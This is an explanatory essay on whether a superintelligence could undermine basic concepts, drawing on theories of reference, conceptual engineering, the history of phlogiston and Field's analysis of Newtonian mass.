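# Could a superintelligence undermine our basic concepts? Conceptual change from phlogiston to truth, existence and happiness

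## What it would mean for a concept to be undermined

The word "jade" refers to two different minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron instead. The two happen to share a texture, and the people who carved and wore jade took it for one stone until chemists examined it more closely. The mistake did little harm, and jewellers still sell both minerals as jade. But although the earlier users knew a great deal about jade, they were wrong about what their word referred to, and they could not have discovered this by reflecting on the word.

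Could a superintelligence make the same kind of discovery about concepts on which much more depends, such as existence, truth and happiness? The philosopher John Messerly (2015) raised a version of this question in *Will Superintelligences Experience Philosophical Distress?*, where he imagined people programming machines to pursue happiness and then finding out that happiness is not worthwhile. They might find out something worse, that "happiness" names nothing in particular, or several things that do not always occur together. The instruction to pursue it would then have no definite content. The physicist Max Tegmark has raised this problem about the goals people might give to advanced machines.

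In this report, a concept is what a thinker uses to sort things and reason about them, and a word usually expresses it. A word's reference is the thing or kind in the world that it picks out. Its extension is everything to which it correctly applies, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. Different concepts can have the same extension. If every creature with a heart also had a kidney, and vice versa, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would have the same extension but express different concepts. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

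A superintelligence could cause problems for our concepts in two ways. It might discover something about the world (what we took for one kind of stone is two) or about the concepts themselves (the rules for using a word contradict each other). Or it might create a device, an institution or a kind of creature that our existing words were not made to cover. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) mentions a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. It seems unlikely that a hidden fact about war settles whether this is true, since people formed the concept when attacks involved soldiers, before engineers made cyberattacks possible. Greater intelligence helps with making discoveries, but it may not help at all with deciding how an old concept applies to a new circumstance,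 because there may be nothing to find out.

### How a word gets its reference

How a discovery affects a concept depends on how words refer. On the descriptive account, a word refers to whatever satisfies the beliefs its users associate with it. "Gold", for example, refers to whatever is a heavy, yellow, malleable metal and fits their other beliefs about gold. On the causal account, a word refers to the kind of thing its users have been in contact with, even if their beliefs about it are wrong.

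In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued for the causal account first with names of people. A speaker may have mostly false beliefs about a man and still be talking about him, because the speaker belongs to a community that uses the name and has passed it down "from link to link". Kripke allows that a description can help introduce a name by pointing out the object, but the description does not become the name's meaning.

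Hilary Putnam made the parallel case for kinds of stuff in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He challenged two assumptions that he found in nearly all earlier theories of meaning: that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in exactly the same psychological state must be talking about the same things.

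Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which resembles Earth in almost every detail. Some of its people speak English. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same in both places, but after learning the chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew this. Putnam imagines a typical English speaker of that time, Oscar, and his exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings, the same inner monologue and the same beliefs about what he calls water. Oscar's word still applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, though their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find that out. Putnam concludes that a speaker's state of mind does not by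 itself determine the extension of his words.

Putnam bases his claim that the word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750 on what a person does when he points to a glass and says "this is water". He offers the contents as a sample, and the word then covers whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Whether a liquid is the same depends on its important physical properties, which may take any amount of research to establish. The speaker also presupposes that the glass holds the stuff other speakers usually call water. If it holds gin, he does not mean his definition to stand.

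Other people also help determine what our words apply to. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly alike, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and his word "beech" to beeches because some other speakers know the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and care whether the gold is real, but only a few can test it, and everyone else's use of the word depends on those few. Putnam remarks that one person can use a hammer but a steamship needs a crew, and that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools of the first kind. The experts in this account need not be human. If people came to rely on a superintelligence to tell them what is gold, or what is a disease, it would have the role that assayers and physicians have now.

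### One discovery, two results

Kripke asks his audience to imagine that gold is actually blue, and that everyone has taken it for yellow because of an optical illusion caused by peculiar air around the mines. Kant thought that being a yellow metal was part of the concept of gold. If he and the descriptive account are both right, nothing fits the concept, and the newspapers should announce that gold does not exist. Kripke thinks they would announce that gold has turned out to be blue. The same discovery, on the same evidence, would show that the concept is empty if the descriptive account is right, but would only correct a belief about gold if the causal account is.

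The history of water fits Kripke's view. In 1750 many educated people still counted water as an element, a substance with no parts. By the end of the century chemists had shown that it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. If "water" could refer only to something that met a strict description including "element", this discovery would have meant that water did not exist, but nobody drew that conclusion.

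A defender of descriptions can loosen them by requiring a thing to satisfy only most of the list, or its most important items. Kripke replies that the whole list could be wrong. If explorers had been deceived about tigers' stripes, colour, diet and number of legs, it would still be right to say that tigers are unlike what we thought. Conversely, an animal that matched the dictionary entry in every outward respect but proved on dissection to be a reptile would not be a tiger.

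Philosophers disagree about whether a surprising discovery would change what we believe about a thing or show that the thing doesn't exist. Putnam had earlier imagined that cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars, and he described this as a discovery about cats. The philosopher Jerrold Katz answered that we should instead say there are no cats. Putnam calls this bad linguistics, because nobody in that situation would say "there are no cats in the world". He is less sure what we should say if pencils turned out to be organisms, with nerves and offspring. He thinks one might reasonably say either that pencils are organisms or that there are no pencils. Some words, however, are defined by a description. "Hunter" means someone who hunts, and no research into the inner structure of hunters could show otherwise.

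The causal account protects a concept only if people were in contact with something real and the samples were of one kind. Putnam grants that if people had been suffering from a collective hallucination, it would be correct to say that there never were any cats. And if the samples share no inner structure, the term applies to things on the basis of their surface features, as with diseases whose typical cases have only their symptoms in common.

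The case for the causal account also depends heavily on readers' own judgement. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call Putnam's intuition that XYZ is not water crucial to his entire argument. Most philosophers share that intuition. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), externalism being the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. This agreement is good evidence about water and elms, but weaker evidence about truth or existence, because nobody introduced those words by pointing to a sample.

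Putnam's Archimedes example comes closest to the position in which a superintelligence might put everyone else. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold in ancient Greece but fails the modern ones. Putnam says Archimedes would have been mistaken in calling it gold. He defends overruling Archimedes on the grounds that we have the better theory and, more persuasively, that we could have shown him the difference. If we had melted the piece in front of him, it might have separated into two metals. Archimedes could have seen that it behaved differently from the rest of his gold without knowing any chemistry, and he would probably have given way in the end.

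On this picture, a correction is a change that the earlier user could come to accept by his own standards. It is far from obvious that a superintelligence could always take us through the equivalent of the melting, and doing so would be harder still if, as some philosophers suspect, humanity lacks the right basic categories. Putnam also says that "same liquid" means alike in the important properties, and that importance depends on interests, so a person who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. This raises a further difficulty, because a mind with other interests might sort the samples differently without having found any mistake of ours.

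### Five findings and five responses

An inquiry into a concept can end in one of five ways. This classification is for convenience and is not standard. Philosophers tend to discuss the outcomes separately and under various names.

In the mildest case, a concept is corrected. It keeps its reference while beliefs about the thing change, as happened with water. A concept may instead prove empty and pick out nothing, as "cat" would if cats had been a shared hallucination. It is indeterminate when past use fits several candidates for its reference equally well. Jade comes close to this, but its users were content to let the word cover both minerals. They would have had a problem if they had needed jade to be a single stone, say because a law or a medical treatment depended on it. A concept is unsettled when its established use doesn't determine whether it applies to a new kind of case. Astronomers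 faced this problem after they found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. The everyday concept of a planet had no accepted definition, so nobody could say whether they had found a tenth planet, as Pinder (2018) recounts in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*.

Last, a concept is incoherent when the rules for using it lead to contradiction. For example, a club's rules might grant membership to everyone who has paid and deny it to everyone who has lost the membership vote. These rules could work for years, but once someone pays and loses the vote, they imply that this person both is and is not a member.

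A concept is undermined only when it turns out to be empty, indeterminate, unsettled or incoherent, and this matters to the people who use it. Correcting a concept is ordinary learning and does not undermine it. Without the condition that the failure matters to users, the question would become trivial, because almost every word has borderline cases. "Tree" has many, but foresters can still use the word.

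People can respond to a finding about a concept by keeping the concept as it is, revising it, splitting it, replacing it or dropping it. When jade turned out to be two different minerals, jewellers kept the concept while mineralogists split it. Astronomers wrote a new definition of "planet" that excluded Eris and removed Pluto from the list. The choice depends on what people want the concept for, and two groups can respond differently to the same finding without either being confused. So a superintelligence could be entirely right about a finding and still have no special authority over how people respond to it.

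### Changing the concept or changing the subject

Deliberately revising concepts is called conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) describes it as assessing the devices with which people represent the world, proposing improvements to them, and trying to bring the improvements into use. The practice is much older than the name. Its best-known model is explication, the logician Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should also be precise, simple and fruitful, by which Carnap meant that it enters into many general laws. His example was the step from "warmer", which depends on sensation, to "temperature", which a thermometer measures and which figures in the gas laws. People may still use the old concept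 elsewhere, as a physicist might use "warmer" at home but not at work.

P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher who studied everyday language, objected in 1963 that this procedure does not solve philosophical problems. He wrote that to answer a puzzle about an everyday concept by laying down rules for a scientific one is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

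People use ordinary concepts to plead in court, to judge one another's characters and to describe how things feel, while scientific concepts serve narrower purposes. The puzzles arise in the ordinary uses. For example, if the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, is it really either? A thermometer reading doesn't answer that question. Strawson thinks a solution has to show which step in the puzzling line of thought went wrong and why it looked right.

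The objection matters for superintelligence. If people ask a machine to make them happy, and it finds their concept of happiness defective and pursues an improved one, it is unclear whether they have got what they asked for.

One reply to Strawson's critique draws on the causal account of reference. Pinder notes that Strawson traces puzzles to our concepts. But if "knowledge" refers to a real kind, as "water" does, then a puzzle about knowledge comes from confusion about that kind, and someone who studies the kind more closely has not changed the subject. The reply helps only where such a kind exists.

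Herman Cappelen, one of the editors of the 2020 volume, replies that topics are coarser than extensions. The extension of "war" could expand to include cyberattacks, and people before and after the change would still be discussing war, if the change stayed within certain limits. There clearly are limits, since replacing the concept of a cow with the concept of a fox does not improve anyone's understanding of cows. But as Koch and colleagues point out, Cappelen has no account of what a topic is, so his reply does not explain how to tell whether a change has preserved the topic.

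Sawyer instead offers the example of "fish". In the seventeenth century the word perhaps covered whales, and now it does not, yet we say that people discovered that whales are not fish, not that they changed the topic. She argues that concepts tie a word to its topic while its extension shifts. The example is convincing, but it looks very like a correction, which is an easier case than a dispute over free will. If one party to such a dispute adopts an improved concept halfway through and the other does not, they may go on contradicting each other in words while no longer disagreeing about anything.

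Jennifer Nado and Jared Riggs deny that it matters whether revising a concept changes the subject. Nado imagines a God of Semantics who reveals that "marriage" has always referred, and always will refer, only to unions of a man and a woman. Reformers would keep persuading people to classify same-sex couples together with opposite-sex couples, because they wanted the change in practice. That seems right about reformers, who know what they want and can check whether they have achieved it. People who receive an improved concept of happiness from a superintelligence whose reasoning they cannot follow are in a worse position, because they may have only its assurance that the new concept serves the purposes of the old one.

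Some concepts may be impossible to revise. David Chalmers and Matti Eklund have defended the idea that a few concepts, which Chalmers calls bedrock concepts, are too basic for us to engineer. Burgess and colleagues observe that there is no easy way to tell which concepts these are, or whether being stuck with a concept counts in its favour. They add that criticising the most basic concepts is awkward because the critic often has to use the concept under attack. For example, someone who argues that the concept of truth is defective presumably offers that conclusion as true.

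## Phlogiston: a scientific concept that named nothing

Truth may be too basic to give up, but scientists have given up concepts on which a whole science once depended. The usual example is phlogiston, a substance that most eighteenth-century chemists believed was present in everything that burns. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl defined it as what burning things give off. On this view, charcoal burns well and leaves little ash because it is rich in phlogiston. A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can take up only so much phlogiston. A mouse in the jar dies for the same reason, since breathing also releases phlogiston.

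The theory covered metals too. Lead heated in air turns into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx and took to be lead without its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into lead, and they supposed that phlogiston passed into it from the charcoal. The theory therefore treated burning, breathing and the formation of a calx as one process, and smelting as its reverse. Modern chemists still group them this way, but describe the process as combination with oxygen.

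On 1 August 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley used a lens to heat the red calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He reports that water did not absorb the gas and that a candle burned in it with a "remarkably vigorous flame", which surprised him more than he could express. After some false starts he explained the gas in Stahl's terms and called it dephlogisticated air. He reasoned that the calx must have taken in phlogiston to become mercury, leaving the air short of phlogiston. A candle burned vigorously in this air, he thought, because it had plenty of room for the phlogiston the candle gave off.

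The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier ran the process in both directions and weighed what he could. In his textbook of 1789, the *Traité élémentaire de chimie*, he describes keeping four ounces of mercury close to boiling for twelve days in a vessel that held about 50 cubic inches of air. Red particles formed on the mercury, and the air shrank to 42 or 43 cubic inches. What remained put out a taper and suffocated animals within seconds. He then heated the red particles, which weighed 45 grains, and obtained 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a taper burned dazzlingly. When he mixed this gas with the spoiled air, he got something very close to ordinary air. (He warns that his figures combine two or three runs of the experiment.)

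The calx had lost 3½ grains in becoming mercury. If it had absorbed phlogiston, it should have become heavier. Lavoisier put the weight of the gas at about half a grain per cubic inch, so the gas he collected weighed between 3½ and 4 grains, which accounts for the loss. When he burned 100 grains of iron in the gas, the iron gained about 35 grains and 70 cubic inches of gas disappeared, which at half a grain per cubic inch is also 35 grains. The iron had evidently taken something in, and the weights gave no evidence that it had lost anything.

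This was a serious problem for the theory, but its defenders had answers. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang notes in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that a few gave phlogiston a negative weight, while others more sensibly accepted that a metal absorbs something from the air but held that it also loses phlogiston. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan suggested that the metal absorbed water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). But chemists could not extract fixed air from a calx that contained no carbon, and Kirwan eventually conceded defeat. In 1784 Henry Cavendish proposed a better version, in which hydrogen was water with added phlogiston and oxygen was water deprived of it, so the two combined to make plain water. He thought phlogiston explained the phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory.

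Lavoisier's own theory contained a substance that does not exist. He believed that the heat of a fire came from caloric, a weightless fluid stored in oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without any surrounding air, and the oxygen in it is solid. Chang concludes that it is hard to say which theory fitted the evidence worse. That may be right about the 1780s as a whole, but to explain how a metal forms a calx, Lavoisier needed only one substance, which had a measurable weight, while his opponents needed both that substance and phlogiston.

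### What the words referred to

No single substance leaves every burning body, so nothing fits Stahl's definition, and on the descriptive account of reference "phlogiston" is an empty term. On the simplest causal account, "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen, because chemists were in contact with oxygen whenever they watched something burn. Stahl's only mistake would then have been to think that it left the wood rather than entered it. Most philosophers reject this. They conclude that when people introduce a word for something unobserved in order to explain what they observe, a description must help fix the word's reference.

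But if "phlogiston" is empty, the rest of the vocabulary seems to go with it. There can be no air without its phlogiston if there was never any phlogiston to remove, and then everything Priestley wrote about dephlogisticated air was about nothing. Yet he had breathed the stuff. Philip Kitcher took up this problem in 1978, in a paper that Balashov and Rosenberg (2002) reprint in *Philosophy of Science*. He begins by setting the two theories' descriptions of the same reactions next to each other:

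| Reaction | Phlogiston chemists | Modern chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a metal in air | Calx and phlogisticated air | Metal oxide and air poor in oxygen |
| Heating the red calx of mercury | Mercury and dephlogisticated air | Mercury and oxygen |
| Putting a metal in acid | Salt and inflammable air | Salt and hydrogen |
| Passing steam over hot iron | Calx of iron and inflammable air | Iron oxide and hydrogen |

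Kitcher argues that "dephlogisticated air" can't be translated everywhere as "oxygen", as the table might suggest, or by any other single term, because different uses of the expression got their reference in different ways. To find out what a particular use referred to, we look for the event that started the chain of causes leading to it, which he calls the initiating event. This may be an occasion when somebody picked a thing out by description, as Stahl did with phlogiston, or an encounter with the thing itself. We choose the event that best explains why the speaker said what he said, assuming that his beliefs and desires were connected with each other and with the world much as ours are.

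An expression's reference potential is the full set of events from which a community's uses of it normally start. After 1774 the reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" contained two kinds of event, Stahl's definition and the experiments with the gas. The two were linked by the hypothesis that removing phlogiston from air yields the same gas that comes off the red calx of mercury. Priestley's allies all accepted this hypothesis, so they could move between the two ways of identifying the gas without noticing. Lavoisier rejected it, but he knew that Priestley believed it, so he could follow him easily enough.

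Stathis Psillos, in *Kitcher on Reference* (1997), describes this as a context-sensitive theory. The main objection is that it is unclear what in the context makes one use refer to oxygen and the next to nothing. Priestley always thought he was talking about a single gas that came from the calx and lacked phlogiston, so he had no reason to mean different things at different times. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls this a retrospection problem. Later readers, who know what chemists went on to discover, pick out the beliefs that supposedly fixed the reference, but the chemists at the time made no such selection.

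The objection is less damaging to some of Priestley's sentences than to others. In one, he says he had "ascertained the superior goodness of dephlogisticated air by mice living in it" and then decided to try it himself. If we replace the technical term with "the gas in the jar", the sentence is still true, and Priestley still has the same reason to write it. In another, he asks how the new gas comes to be "so much dephlogisticated". No substitution helps here, because he wants to know what removed the phlogiston, and there was no phlogiston to remove. Kitcher's account gives the right result for both sentences, and it needs little hindsight, because anyone in 1775 could have seen that Priestley was reporting an observation in the first and offering an explanation in the second.

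These two sentences are easy to interpret partly because of their grammar. The first contains a name for a gas, while the second contains a description of what had happened to it and refers to oxygen separately, as "this new species of air". Suppose Priestley had written that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle alight because it has so much room for phlogiston. He would have used the term once both to report a fact about oxygen and to explain that fact by something that does not exist. It is doubtful that any fact determines which initiating event lies behind such a sentence. Thorsteinsson tries to solve this problem with the philosopher Hartry Field's idea of partial reference, on which a single expression can be related to more than one candidate without referring determinately to any of them.

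The chemists seem to have managed well without a theory of how their terms referred. *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements*, a conference paper on their practice, describes researchers who used several names for one gas interchangeably when they wrote to supporters of the rival theory. "Dephlogisticated air" had nearly exact equivalents in the other vocabulary, but the word "dephlogisticated" had none. We would expect this if samples of the gas fixed what the name referred to, since both sides could make the gas and put a candle in it, but only one side believed in the process the adjective described.

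The word "oxygen" was also based on a mistake. Lavoisier coined it to mean "acid-generator" because he thought all acids contain the gas, and he predicted that chemists would one day extract some from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid), which contains none. Chemists later gave up this belief but kept the word. The concepts of oxygen and phlogiston were both introduced with false descriptions. In the terms used here, the concept of oxygen was corrected, because chemists had jars of the gas, whereas the concept of phlogiston was empty.

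In 1783 Priestley believed that inflammable air was pure phlogiston, and he predicted that heating a calx of lead in it would turn the calx back into metal. When he tried it, the lead appeared and the gas was used up. Lavoisier replied that the calx must have given up oxygen, which had joined with the gas to form water. Priestley had collected his gas over water, so he could not have noticed any extra water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found it. Kitcher allows that during this period Priestley and Kirwan sometimes referred to hydrogen when they wrote "phlogiston". If other chemists had adopted that usage and stuck to it, schoolchildren might now learn that water is made of phlogiston and oxygen, and historians would say that Stahl had been wrong about what phlogiston does. Whether a concept ends up empty or corrected can depend on how people use the word after a discovery,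 as well as on the discovery itself.

### What past failures imply about present concepts

The American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) argued in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that phlogiston was a typical case, which makes it matter more to the general question. He was arguing against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least approximately true and that their central terms refer to real things. As Psillos sets out the argument, Laudan lists theories that were once successful and fruitful but were false, and whose central terms referred to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, the effluvia that supposedly explained static electricity, phlogiston and caloric. Laudan says the list could go on "ad nauseam". People who held those theories had the same grounds for confidence that physicists have now, so the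 record should make us less confident that the terms in present theories refer to anything. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

Laudan also argued that a theory's terms can refer without making it successful, just as a theory can succeed when its terms refer to nothing. A handout by Lu on Laudan's paper gives the example of early atomic theories in chemistry, which had little success although their central terms referred.

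The list establishes that much. Priestley's detailed prediction about lead was a real success, and it rested on the idea that a metal is a calx plus phlogiston. The conclusion that most present terms are probably empty is harder to justify. To estimate a failure rate, one would also have to count the terms that have survived, such as "oxygen", and decide how much success a theory needs before it is counted. Humoral medicine lasted a very long time but cured few people, so its collapse is little evidence about theories that predict measurements to many decimal places.

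Realists have mostly replied by becoming more selective. Kitcher and Psillos both hold that we should believe only the parts of a theory responsible for its successes, and that these parts tend to survive. On this view, scientists could give up caloric and keep the laws of heat. Phlogiston is an awkward case for them because it is hard to describe Priestley's reasoning about lead without it. There is also a danger of hindsight, as there was with Priestley's sentences. If we identify the parts responsible for a theory's successes by checking which parts survived, their survival is unsurprising.

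Structural realists make a still weaker claim, that scientists keep the relations a theory describes even when they turn out to be wrong about the things that stand in those relations. In a 2011 paper, James Ladyman argued that phlogiston theory correctly described some of the causal structure of the world, and that realists should worry less about whether its terms referred. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, likewise find substantial continuity of structure between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. For example, chemists had ranked metals by how rich they were in phlogiston, judging by how easily they burned, and the ranking survives as one of affinity for oxygen. Chemists therefore lost little of their ability to predict which metals would burn more readily, although they had to give up any hope of isolating phlogiston. The grouping of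 burning with breathing also survives.

Chang draws a different lesson in a later book, where he argues that chemists dropped phlogiston too soon. He says they had used it to track something that chemists would now call energy, which Lavoisier's system handled badly. His history gives this some support. He names two dozen people who rejected Lavoisier's theory or tried to stay neutral, and he cites Douglas Allchin's research on chemists who used oxygen to explain weights but kept phlogiston to explain heat and light. Modern chemistry also holds that a metal loses electrons when it combines with oxygen, so something does leave the metal, as phlogiston theory held.

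One could then say that phlogiston exists and consists of electrons, but that would be a decision about how to use the word. Electrons do not escape into the air as Stahl's substance was meant to, and they have many properties that no phlogiston chemist suspected. Eighteenth-century usage does not settle whether we should call them phlogiston. Chang's case is better as an argument about research, since two imperfect concepts may lead chemists to more discoveries than one does. It does not show that the word referred to anything. A superintelligence that found similar gaps in present physics might tell us that dark energy does not exist or that it is not what we thought, and both could be fair reports of the same finding.

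### Concepts that belong to no single theory

All the terms on Laudan's list came into use to explain something. Stahl's followers saw wood burn and supposed that phlogiston was responsible. But the list doesn't include "wood" or "burn", or even "air", although air turned out to be a mixture and not the element people had thought it was. Kitcher takes it for granted that expressions such as "is emitted from" and "is absorbed by" kept their reference throughout the dispute. If they hadn't, Lavoisier's weighings could not have counted as evidence against anyone's theory. An induction from explanatory posits to words of this other kind is weak, because explanatory posits run a greater risk of naming nothing.

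The induction has even less force against existence and truth, since nobody can add an entry to the list without using both concepts. They may still turn out to be incoherent, but showing that would take a different kind of argument.

It is less clear which side of the line happiness falls on. Eliminative materialists such as the philosopher Paul Churchland hold that everyday talk about the mind is itself a theory, and that the terms it posits, such as "belief" and "desire", may turn out to name nothing, as "phlogiston" did. If "happiness" is also such a term, the induction applies to it too. One way to judge is to ask what people would have left if they gave up the theory. Priestley would still have had his gas if he had given up phlogiston. Someone who stops believing in an immaterial soul has no comparable sample. A person who gave up every theory of happiness would still remember good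 days, but it would still be unclear whether those days had any one thing in common.

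## Mass: a concept that named two things at once

Two different quantities fitted the word "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, about equally well, whereas nothing fitted "phlogiston". This ambiguity did no harm for more than two hundred years, and nobody had any reason to suspect it.

Isaac Newton's followers held that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. Momentum is roughly how hard a moving body is to stop, and it matters in physics because it is conserved. When two balls collide, one gains whatever momentum the other loses. They also held that a body's mass is the same in every frame of reference, meaning every standpoint from which positions and speeds can be measured. A suitcase on a moving train has a high speed measured from the platform and none measured from the next seat, but Newtonians took it for granted that its mass would be the same from both.

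Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. If the theory is correct, no quantity satisfies both principles. The conserved momentum of a body moving at speed v is

p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light and m₀ is the body's rest mass, the mass that someone travelling alongside it would measure. If some quantity multiplied by v is to give this momentum, it has to be m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), which physicists call the relativistic mass. But this grows with the body's speed, and the speed depends on the frame of reference, so relativistic mass differs from one frame to another. Rest mass is the same in every frame, but rest mass times velocity gives too little momentum.

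We could save both principles by taking "momentum" to mean rest mass times velocity. But then collisions between fast bodies would not conserve momentum, and Newtonians were at least as sure of conservation as of anything else they believed about the subject.

### Why nobody noticed

A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms, because v²/c² is 0.36, √(1 − 0.36) is 0.8, and 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. A physicist who used the rest mass in Newton's formula for momentum would get four-fifths of the true figure, an error that anyone equipped to measure such a body would notice immediately.

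The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed the factor is about 1.000000005, so for a kilogram of sugar on the Earth, as measured from the Sun, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about five millionths of a gram. A kitchen scale could not detect this difference, however sensitive it was, because it moves with the sugar. The sugar is at rest relative to the scale, so in the scale's frame the two quantities are equal.

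This makes mass a harder case than jade. A jeweller could have sorted jade into two piles long before anyone knew the chemistry. Nobody could have found the difference between rest mass and relativistic mass by sorting samples, because every body has both. To find it, people needed either to observe very fast bodies or to have a theory of how such bodies behave.

### Partial denotation

Hartry Field asked what Newton's word "mass" referred to in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). If it referred to rest mass, the momentum principle was false. If it referred to relativistic mass, it was false that mass is the same in every frame. Field found no basis for choosing between these answers. If the word referred to nothing, then nobody before Einstein ever said anything true about the mass of a stone.

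Field concluded that "mass" partially denoted both rest mass and relativistic mass, and fully denoted neither. To judge an old sentence containing the word, he proposed reading it twice, once with each quantity in place of "mass". The sentence was true if it holds on both readings, false if it fails on both, and otherwise neither.

| What a Newtonian might say | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
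|---|---|---|---|
| "This stone has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms" (after weighing it on a pan balance) | True | True | True |
| "Momentum is mass times velocity" | False | True | Neither |
| "Mass is the same in every frame of reference" | True | False | Neither |
| "Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in every frame" | False | False | False |

The combined claim is false although neither of its parts is false. Newton's mistake was to hold the two principles together, so there is no answer to the question of which one he got wrong. The rule also explains how people could build bridges and predict tides with an indeterminate concept, because the sentences they relied on had the same truth value on both readings, to within any margin they could measure.

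Field distinguishes this from ordinary ambiguity. "Bank" is ambiguous, but a person who says it normally means either a river bank or a business. A modern physicist who uses "mass" for both quantities likewise means one or the other on each occasion. Newton had only one meaning for the word, and every use of it was tied to both quantities.

Kitcher's method of tracing each use of a word to its initiating event is hard to apply to "mass", because when a Newtonian weighs a stone, both quantities are present with the same value, so the event does not determine which one the word refers to. Kitcher wrote in 1978 that he knew of no convincing example from the history of science that required Field's apparatus, though he and Kyle Stanford later offered one. Mass seems to be another good example.

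Field also thought that many present scientific terms are indeterminate, and in 1979 the philosopher David Papineau argued that this undermines Field's verdicts. If "rest mass" partially denotes several things that physicists have yet to distinguish, we cannot use it to show that Newton's sentence about the stone was simply true. In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), Papineau argued that although theories define their terms imprecisely, this doesn't normally make the reference of those terms indeterminate. His earlier objection is a fair warning about the details, but it seems unlikely to affect the verdict on the stone. If physicists split rest mass again, they will presumably leave the readings of pan balances unchanged, as Einstein did.

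### Could we find this in our own words?

In the later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field places mass in a longer series of terms that turned out to be indeterminate. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, the force with which gravity pulls on a body. Suppose a rock on the Moon has more mass than a rock on the Earth but weighs less. In the older sense of "heavier", there is no fact about which rock is heavier. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier" was indeterminate, and Einstein discovered the same about "mass". Field suspects that some terms in Einstein's later theory of gravitation are indeterminate too, because physicists expect the quantities it describes to make no sense at very small scales. A superintelligence might well discover that more of our terms are indeterminate, and we could not say in advance which ones.

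The philosopher Steve Leeds grants that earlier theories had indeterminate terms but denies that it makes sense to say so of our own. On his view, we can say only that our word "mass" refers to mass. Field replies that "'mass' refers to mass" is true whether or not the word is indeterminate. If we read "mass" as rest mass, we must also read "refers" so that it links the word to rest mass, and likewise for relativistic mass. A Newtonian could therefore have said with complete confidence that "mass" referred to mass and to nothing else, without learning that his word was indeterminate.

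Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, rejects indeterminacy. He holds that even "rich" has an exact boundary, which we can never know. Field takes this to imply that there is also a hidden fact about whether people before Newton meant mass or weight, an idea he finds "beyond belief". If Williamson is right, an omniscient god would presumably know such facts, as Field remarks, and a superintelligence might know some of them. If Field is right, there is nothing more to know once we have described how people used the word and how the two quantities differ. Field's view is more plausible for mass, since it is hard to see what in Newton's practice could have singled out one quantity when the two always agreed.

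Indeterminacy does not always matter, however. Field borrows an example from Robert Brandom about a community that develops the mathematics of complex numbers in isolation. Minus one has two square roots, which we call i and −i and they write as a forward and a backward slash. The two roots behave so symmetrically that no fact could settle which slash means i, and every theorem comes out true either way. In the terms used here, the concept is indeterminate but not undermined. "Mass" was indeterminate in much the same way, without being undermined, until physicists had to deal with bodies moving at a good fraction of the speed of light.

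### Did the word mean rest mass all along?

The philosophers of science John Earman and Arthur Fine answered Field in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). They accepted that a word could partially denote two things, but denied that "mass" had done so. In their view, Newton referred to rest mass, and physicists still do. If they are right, the concept of mass was corrected, as the concept of water was, because Newton had the right quantity but was mistaken about how it relates to momentum.

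Present usage is only weak evidence that Newton meant rest mass. Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone, and tables of particles list a single mass for the electron, whatever its speed. Physicists have little need for the term "relativistic mass", because that quantity multiplied by c² is the body's total energy, which already has a name. But many twentieth-century textbooks taught that mass increases with speed, and if physicists had settled on that usage, someone could now argue just as easily that Newton had meant relativistic mass all along.

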